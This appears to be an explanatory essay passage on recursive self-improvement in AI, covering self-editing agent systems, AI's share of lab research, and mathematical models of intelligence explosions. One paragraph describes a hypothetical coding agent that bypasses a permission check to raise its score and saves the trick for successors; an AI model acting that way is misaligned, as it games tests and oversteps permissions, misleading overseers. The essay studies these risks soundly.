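These notes are a very simple model of the system's origins, because they record which changes produced the current version and why some changes failed. Zhang and colleagues think that keeping them helped the meta agents on the new task, though this is a qualitative judgment. If they are right, knowing its own history can make a system a better designer, even if it doesn't strictly need that knowledge. But the notes cover only one run, and the meta agent based them on records that the researchers supplied.

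### What people still fix

A hyperagent can't change its underlying language model, the tests, the task data or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also couldn't change how the system chooses parents, though Zhang and colleagues report preliminary work on letting it do so. They say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used a similar method to design optimisers, programs that search for the best solution to a problem. These optimisers themselves learn. One agent edits the optimiser, while another edits both agents' instructions. The researchers report that the resulting optimisers beat human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. People still chose the language model, the scoring formula and the limit of 100 rounds.

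Other researchers have changed the model itself. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, trained a language model on the results of searches for better machine-learning programs. The model learned to draft, improve and debug programs, and to combine two into one. With the search software unchanged, it earned medals in an average of 60.61% of attempts at past machine-learning competitions, up from 39.39% before the training.

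That experiment removes the most important limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose model never learned anything. But people designed the training method and decided what counted as success. *Frontis-MA1* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a sustained process in which each upgraded system improves the method that produces its successors, and presents its own work as a step towards this goal.

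| System | What it can change | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code | language model, prompt for proposing changes, choice of parents, tests |
| Hyperagents | the agent's code and the procedure that edits it | language model, choice of parents, tests, number of rounds |
| Hyper Algorithm Design Agent | the optimiser and both agents' instructions | language model, scoring, number of rounds |
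| *Frontis-MA1* | the model's parameters and the programs it writes | training method, types of change, tests |

Keeping the tests fixed prevents a system from raising its score by making them easier, but even fixed tests can reward the wrong thing. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that bypasses a permission check, gets a high score and saves the trick as a reusable skill, which later versions could inherit. A successor can therefore look better on every test its designer runs and still be worse in some way the tests don't measure, which is the practical form of the problem Schmidhuber tried to solve with proofs.

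### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies also use AI to develop their next models, including the training that most of these experiments leave out. The companies' own figures measure different things:

- Code: Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its own software in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.
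- Leading research: in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is for August, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.
- Completing assigned tasks: OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities.

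The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings for its index. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September 2026 article by Help Net Security, reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours.

AI's share of the work can also rise without AI replacing anything people did. Suppose researchers complete 100 pieces of work a month, and AI adds 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. AI's share by number is then 26%, although the researchers do as much as before. That percentage would be the same whether the extra experiments were very valuable or nearly worthless. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that Claude's role has grown quickly, but they don't show how good Claude is at designing a successor.

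*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an independent study by Kirgis and colleagues from July 2026, examined the quality of AI agents' research. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An additional run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

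Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Companies have also released stronger models since then. But the result fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, because a system can be very good at well-defined work and still be poor at judging which experiments would answer an open question. Designing a better successor requires both skills.

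### AI as a new evolutionary transition

In 1995, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed the major transitions in evolution. Many of these, including human language, changed how information passes from one generation to the next. Szathmáry and colleagues have since considered whether AI that evolves could be another major transition.

An evolving agent can also read another agent's logs and use them to rewrite its own code, whereas an animal can't copy another animal's memories into its offspring. Weng and colleagues tested this kind of sharing by evolving agents in pairs that pooled their experience. Their best agent solved 71% of SWE-bench Verified. A version based on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which separate lineages shared nothing, reached 56.7% with about the same number of agents.

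Both versions began at 20%, but the researchers switched to a stronger language model for the last third of each run. The rise from 20% to 71% therefore doesn't measure what the agents achieved by redesigning themselves. Comparing the two versions is fairer because both switched models at the same stage.

The agents in these groups remain separate programs, whereas the cells that formed the first animals merged into a larger individual. The software draws each new pair of agents from the whole archive.

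People also set the rules that decide which agents survive, so they act as breeders. If agents could copy themselves and obtain computing power without anyone choosing among them, selection would favour whichever agents spread most successfully, whether or not they were useful to people. Evolution without a breeder could therefore produce agents that, like Tierra's parasites, survive well but design nothing better than themselves.

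Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, describe how researchers are gradually leaving less for people to set in advance. In some systems, agents adapt to one another while their environment stays the same. In others, the tasks and feedback change as well. In the most advanced stage, which they call "emerging", a system can revise its own evolutionary process. They see this as a possible route to open-endedness, which in their formal description includes capability that grows without limit. No finite system could achieve unlimited growth, but it could still revise its own evolutionary process.

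### What would show a successor designed without human direction

Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems by how long changes last, how much of itself the system can change, and how much of the process it runs without outside help. These can vary independently. For example, a hyperagent's changes last and cover most of its code, but people choose its goal and tests.

To design a successor without human direction, a system would have to make changes that persist in the new system and address whatever limits its ability. For current AI, that means training the model as well as writing the program around it. The designing system would also have to decide what to try, run the experiments, judge the results and choose the final version. People could still supply computers and an initial goal, since human engineers also work with budgets and goals that others set. Researchers would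 need a complete record of human interventions, because one well-chosen suggestion could account for most of an improvement.

Researchers would have to show that the successor was a better designer than the original system. They could give both the same computers, data and time, and ask each to design another system. Independent researchers would then test the two new systems on tasks that neither designer had seen. The hyperagent experiment with mathematical grading was a small version of this test, although people supplied the language model and the goal.

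The test would also need a comparison in which the original system keeps designing for as long as the whole process took. Otherwise, gains from extra attempts could look like gains from a better designer, as the fixed-designer version of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows. The test would need several independent runs to rule out luck. If people must judge the results, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they should not know which system produced each design.

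## Would successive improvements run away?

Even if each system designs a better designer, progress could speed up or slow down. The reply to Thorstad left open whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. The pace also depends on how long each round of improvement takes.

### The standard growth model

Most models of self-improvement start from one equation:

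$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the AI's capability, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ determines how much a more capable AI speeds up progress. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before, which is 41% longer if $r=0.5$, the same time if $r=1$, and 29% shorter if $r=1.5$.

If $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.2 per year, the solutions are $(1+0.1t)^2$, $e^{0.2t}$ and $1/(1-0.1t)^2$.

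| Year | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 9 | 55 | no value |

With $r=1.5$, capability passes every finite level before year 10, so the growth is singular. But after two years, the three curves still differ by less than 10%.

People can use this model without believing that capability will become infinite. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that he is not sure anyone in the field believes it will.

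### Where the exponent comes from

The value of $r$ often comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent $\beta$ represents ideas getting harder to find, which was one of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If $\beta$ is 0.5, quadrupling $A$ halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is therefore slower than exponential. Jones attributed technology's exponential growth to the growing population that it supports.

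Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and let $A$ measure how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed stock of chips, $C$, then runs $L=CA$ AI researchers, so doubling efficiency doubles their number. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=1+\lambda-\beta.$$

Growth is singular if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, so that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the rising difficulty. With $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, $r$ is 1.2. If $\beta$ is 0.9 instead, $r$ is 0.7 and progress slows even though machines do all the work.

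Ord points out that the model increases the number of AI researchers but doesn't make them cleverer. Real feedback could be stronger, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, or weaker, since the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

### Faster than exponential, but not singular

Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve. In the standard equation, all such growth reaches infinity in a finite time, but Ord shows that this is a result of using a power of $A$. If $dA/dt=A\ln A$ and $A$ starts at 2, then $A$ is 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. Growth like this could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

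For a general rule $dA/dt=f(A)$, with $f$ always positive, growth is singular if

$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

is finite. The integral adds up the time that each small gain takes. If the total is finite, capability passes every level by then.

This test partly solves the problem of scale that affects Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. A singularity in a particular measure may still mean very little. If the measure is tasks completed per mistake, a system that makes a mistake in 1% of tasks scores about 100, and one that never makes mistakes has an infinite score, although it is only perfect at those tasks.

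### Improvements come in steps

A new AI system can't help design its successor until someone has built it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. The standard equation leaves out this time by treating improvement as continuous, which changes the result.

Suppose capability $A$ starts at 1 and grows continuously according to $dA/dt=A^2$. It becomes infinite at time 1. If improvement instead comes in steps of length 1, with each system adding $A^2$ to its own capability, the series runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is still finite after every step.

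Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. If $T_n$ is the length of generation $n$, Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty$$

and capability eventually passes every level. Generation times must shrink towards zero, and they must do so quickly enough. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the total never exceeds two years. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a thousand generations take about 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit.

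If generation times shrink fast enough, growth can be singular even when each gain is tiny. Ord compares two processes. In the first, generation times shrink as $1/n$ and capability is multiplied by $2^A$ in each generation. In the second, the times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, but capability rises by only $1/n$ each time. Only the second is singular. Yet if both start at 1, the first passes $10^{600}$ after four generations, while the second has reached about 3.1. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast or dangerous it would be over any period people care about. Ord notes that AI could pose serious dangers merely by making research ten times faster.

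### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple intelligence explosion in 1985. Suppose human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. AI researchers then take over, and they run on the computers they are improving. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

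$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=4\text{ years}.$$

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because someone still has to make and test the new machines. The first four doublings are unaffected, but every later one takes three months.

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
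| 4 | unlimited | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 10 | – | about 537 million |

The minimum turns singular growth into exponential growth, at a factor of 16 a year, which would still be far faster than computers have improved so far. With a minimum of one year, the speed after ten years would be only 512 times the original.

The assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work is generous, since Thorstad's evidence on chip research suggests that the work increases. Ord thinks there is especially likely to be a minimum time between generations. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and developing a better training method could take months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out if the model itself doesn't change.

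In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill likewise expect the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which needs new factories. An explosion might therefore begin in software and then have to wait for hardware.

Ord suggests a course of events that resembles the right-hand column of the table. Growth would start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI took over more of the work, and become exponential again at a much faster rate once generation times stopped shrinking. Later it would level off.

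### New things from old ones

These models treat ideas as a stock that researchers add to. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman instead starts from how new things arise, by combining existing ones. He calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study this version of the idea:

$$M_{t+1}=(1-\mu)M_t+\sum_{i=2}^{M_t}\alpha_i\binom{M_t}{i}$$

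$M_t$ is the number of kinds of thing at step $t$, and $\mu$ is the share that disappears at each step. The bracket is the number of possible groups of $i$ things, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of those groups that produce something new.

Suppose nothing disappears and every group of two or more things produces one new thing. Two things form one pair, so the next step has three things. Those form three pairs and one group of three, so the step after that has seven. The next two totals are 127 and about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

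If only 1% of groups produce something new, growth starts very slowly. Two things produce a new one about once in 100 steps, and five produce one about every four steps. Ten things produce about ten new ones in every step, and 20 produce more than 10,000. Cortês and colleagues found that the total passes ten billion after 85 steps. With a success rate of 0.01%, this takes 7,800 steps.

Losses rarely change the pattern. In the 1% example, everything eventually disappears if more than 0.5% of things are lost at each step. At 0.499%, the explosion still happens, after 504 steps.

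In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) model new things appearing at random times. Their model runs in continuous time, and the number of things can reach infinity in a finite time. In one example that starts with ten things, this explosion comes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. The version with discrete time steps can't reach infinity this way, for the same reason that fixed generation times rule out singular growth.

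Steel and colleagues cite the history of tools as an example of this pattern. Human ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago. People had several hundred kinds of tool by the last ice age and have billions today. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the equation also roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules and living species. This is weak evidence, because many equations produce a long plateau and a sudden rise, including the standard one with $r=1.5$.

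### Most combinations are useless

Tying a spoon to a newspaper makes a new object that isn't an improvement on either. The success rate $\alpha_i$ allows for failed combinations, but the equation still counts new things without measuring how good they are.

Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the strongest reply to the argument from combinatorial explosion. He treats each combination, or recipe, as a random draw and asks how good the best one is. Suppose the chance that a recipe scores above $q$ is $e^{-q}$, so excellent recipes are very rare. The best of $N$ recipes then typically scores about $\ln N$.

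| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Typical best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 7 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 28 |

From the first row to the last, the number of recipes grows a billionfold, but the best score only quadruples. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe. Jones proves this for a range of standard distributions in which extreme values are rare. If excellent combinations were more common than these distributions imply, quality could grow faster.

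The calculation also assumes that someone can find the best recipe among a trillion. Cortês and colleagues suggest a future version of their model in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations they can try. How quickly research effort grows would then matter again.

Patents show both rapid combination and a possible limit on it. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014). Inventors kept finding new combinations at a steady rate relative to refinements of old ones, but new building blocks arrived much more slowly over time. Old inventions also fall out of use. The model in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) makes older inventions less likely to contribute to new ones. Ageing of this kind prevents a singularity in some cases, according to *Modelling Singularities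 in Macroevolution* (2024).

Cortês and colleagues also describe a version in which things mostly improve one at a time, by 1% a step, while combinations succeed only once in a million tries. Growth looks exactly exponential until about step 210, when combinations suddenly take over. Jones's objection applies here too, but the example shows why a long steady trend can't rule out a later acceleration.

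### How strong is the feedback now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether AI already improves itself strongly enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their calculation follows one trip around the loop:

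1. Algorithms become twice as efficient. On past trends, this adds about 4.5 points to the index.
2. The more capable AI makes research more productive, by some percentage for every point.
3. The extra research makes algorithms more efficient again. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point rise in the index is enough to double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

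Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. Feedback below that threshold still amplifies improvements. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3% including the first. Above the threshold, each gain would be larger than the last.

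The conclusion is sensitive to several rough numbers:

- The fourfold gain is what staff reported about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by the evaluation organisation METR, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% a point.
- The 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.
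- Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about three to ten times a year. If the true figure were ten and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and feedback of 9% would exceed it.

So the finding is better evidence that nobody has shown a self-sustaining acceleration than that one is far away. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but engineers' productivity is not the same as research effort. Research also needs experiments, and faster coding doesn't add chips to run them on.

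### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration. Forethought's earlier estimate, which favoured acceleration, concerned research that AI had fully automated. In that case, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and growth accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research effort, is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at exactly 1 in their calibration, which puts full automation on the borderline before allowing for chip shortages.

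Researchers also disagree about those shortages. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without more computing power. Data could be another bottleneck. If AI could improve only some of the necessary processes, the kind of bottlenecks Thorstad described would make progress spurt and then stall.

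Even a real acceleration might be limited to work whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code. Lambert has a similar worry that automated research is too narrow.

However, AI seems to be contributing to parts of research beyond coding. When Anthropic compared human researchers' decisions with its models', Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows how much the company values AI assistance but doesn't measure how much the assistance speeds up research.

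In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, but he still considers one credible.

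### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Rapid improvement doesn't show that AI is causing it, because a company can also make faster progress by hiring people and buying chips. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and release, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones in later generations.

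Suppose one unit of capability could make research 20% more productive but also makes further progress 10% harder. If 70% of the benefit reaches the next system, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.4 and gains amplify. If only 25% does, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5 and they fade. In the basic model, spending more money speeds up progress in both cases but doesn't change $\mathcal{R}$.

Here too, generation time limits how fast an initial advantage can grow. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.4 and each generation takes six months, the advantage can't grow by more than about 40% every six months, however much research a company does.

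Burtsev ran the model with several strengths of feedback and measured how long capability took to reach 50% and 80% of an assumed maximum. He set the pace so that, without feedback, capability would reach 50% after 24 years, roughly when surveyed experts expect human-level AI.

| Feedback | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| Always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Briefly a little above 1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
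| Strongly above 1 for a time | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$, so these are illustrations, not forecasts. Even feedback that never amplifies brings the higher level forward by 22 years. Amplification is temporary in every case, because progress gets harder near the maximum. A new scientific idea could raise the maximum and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev's model also shows why watching one laboratory may not be enough. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories leads to a later gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and another 0.4 times as large at the other. Successive gains would shrink at either laboratory alone, but they would grow across the two together, because each gain would lead to later gains totaling 1.1 times its size.

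### What to measure

The most useful measurement would be how much an increase in AI capability speeds up real research. A company could randomly assign an older or a newer model to comparable research teams, give them the same chips, and compare the improvements they make to the next system. Surveys of how productive people feel can't replace this experiment, because AI may save hours on tasks that weren't holding up the research.

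Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public figures for the last of these. Applying Burtsev's model would also require knowing what share of each improvement survives into the next system and how much spreads between companies. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling at some minimum, singular growth would be impossible for as long as that minimum held, however large each gain was.

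Even very good measurements could leave the long-run outcome uncertain. In the standard model with $k=0.2$, capability after ten years is 6.7 if $r=0.95$ and 8.2 if $r=1.05$. Only the second curve becomes singular, in year 100, and $r$ might change before then. The condition for singular growth depends on every later generation, so past measurements can't confirm or rule it out without assumptions about the future. They could, however, show whether the next few generations are likely to arrive faster than the last few.
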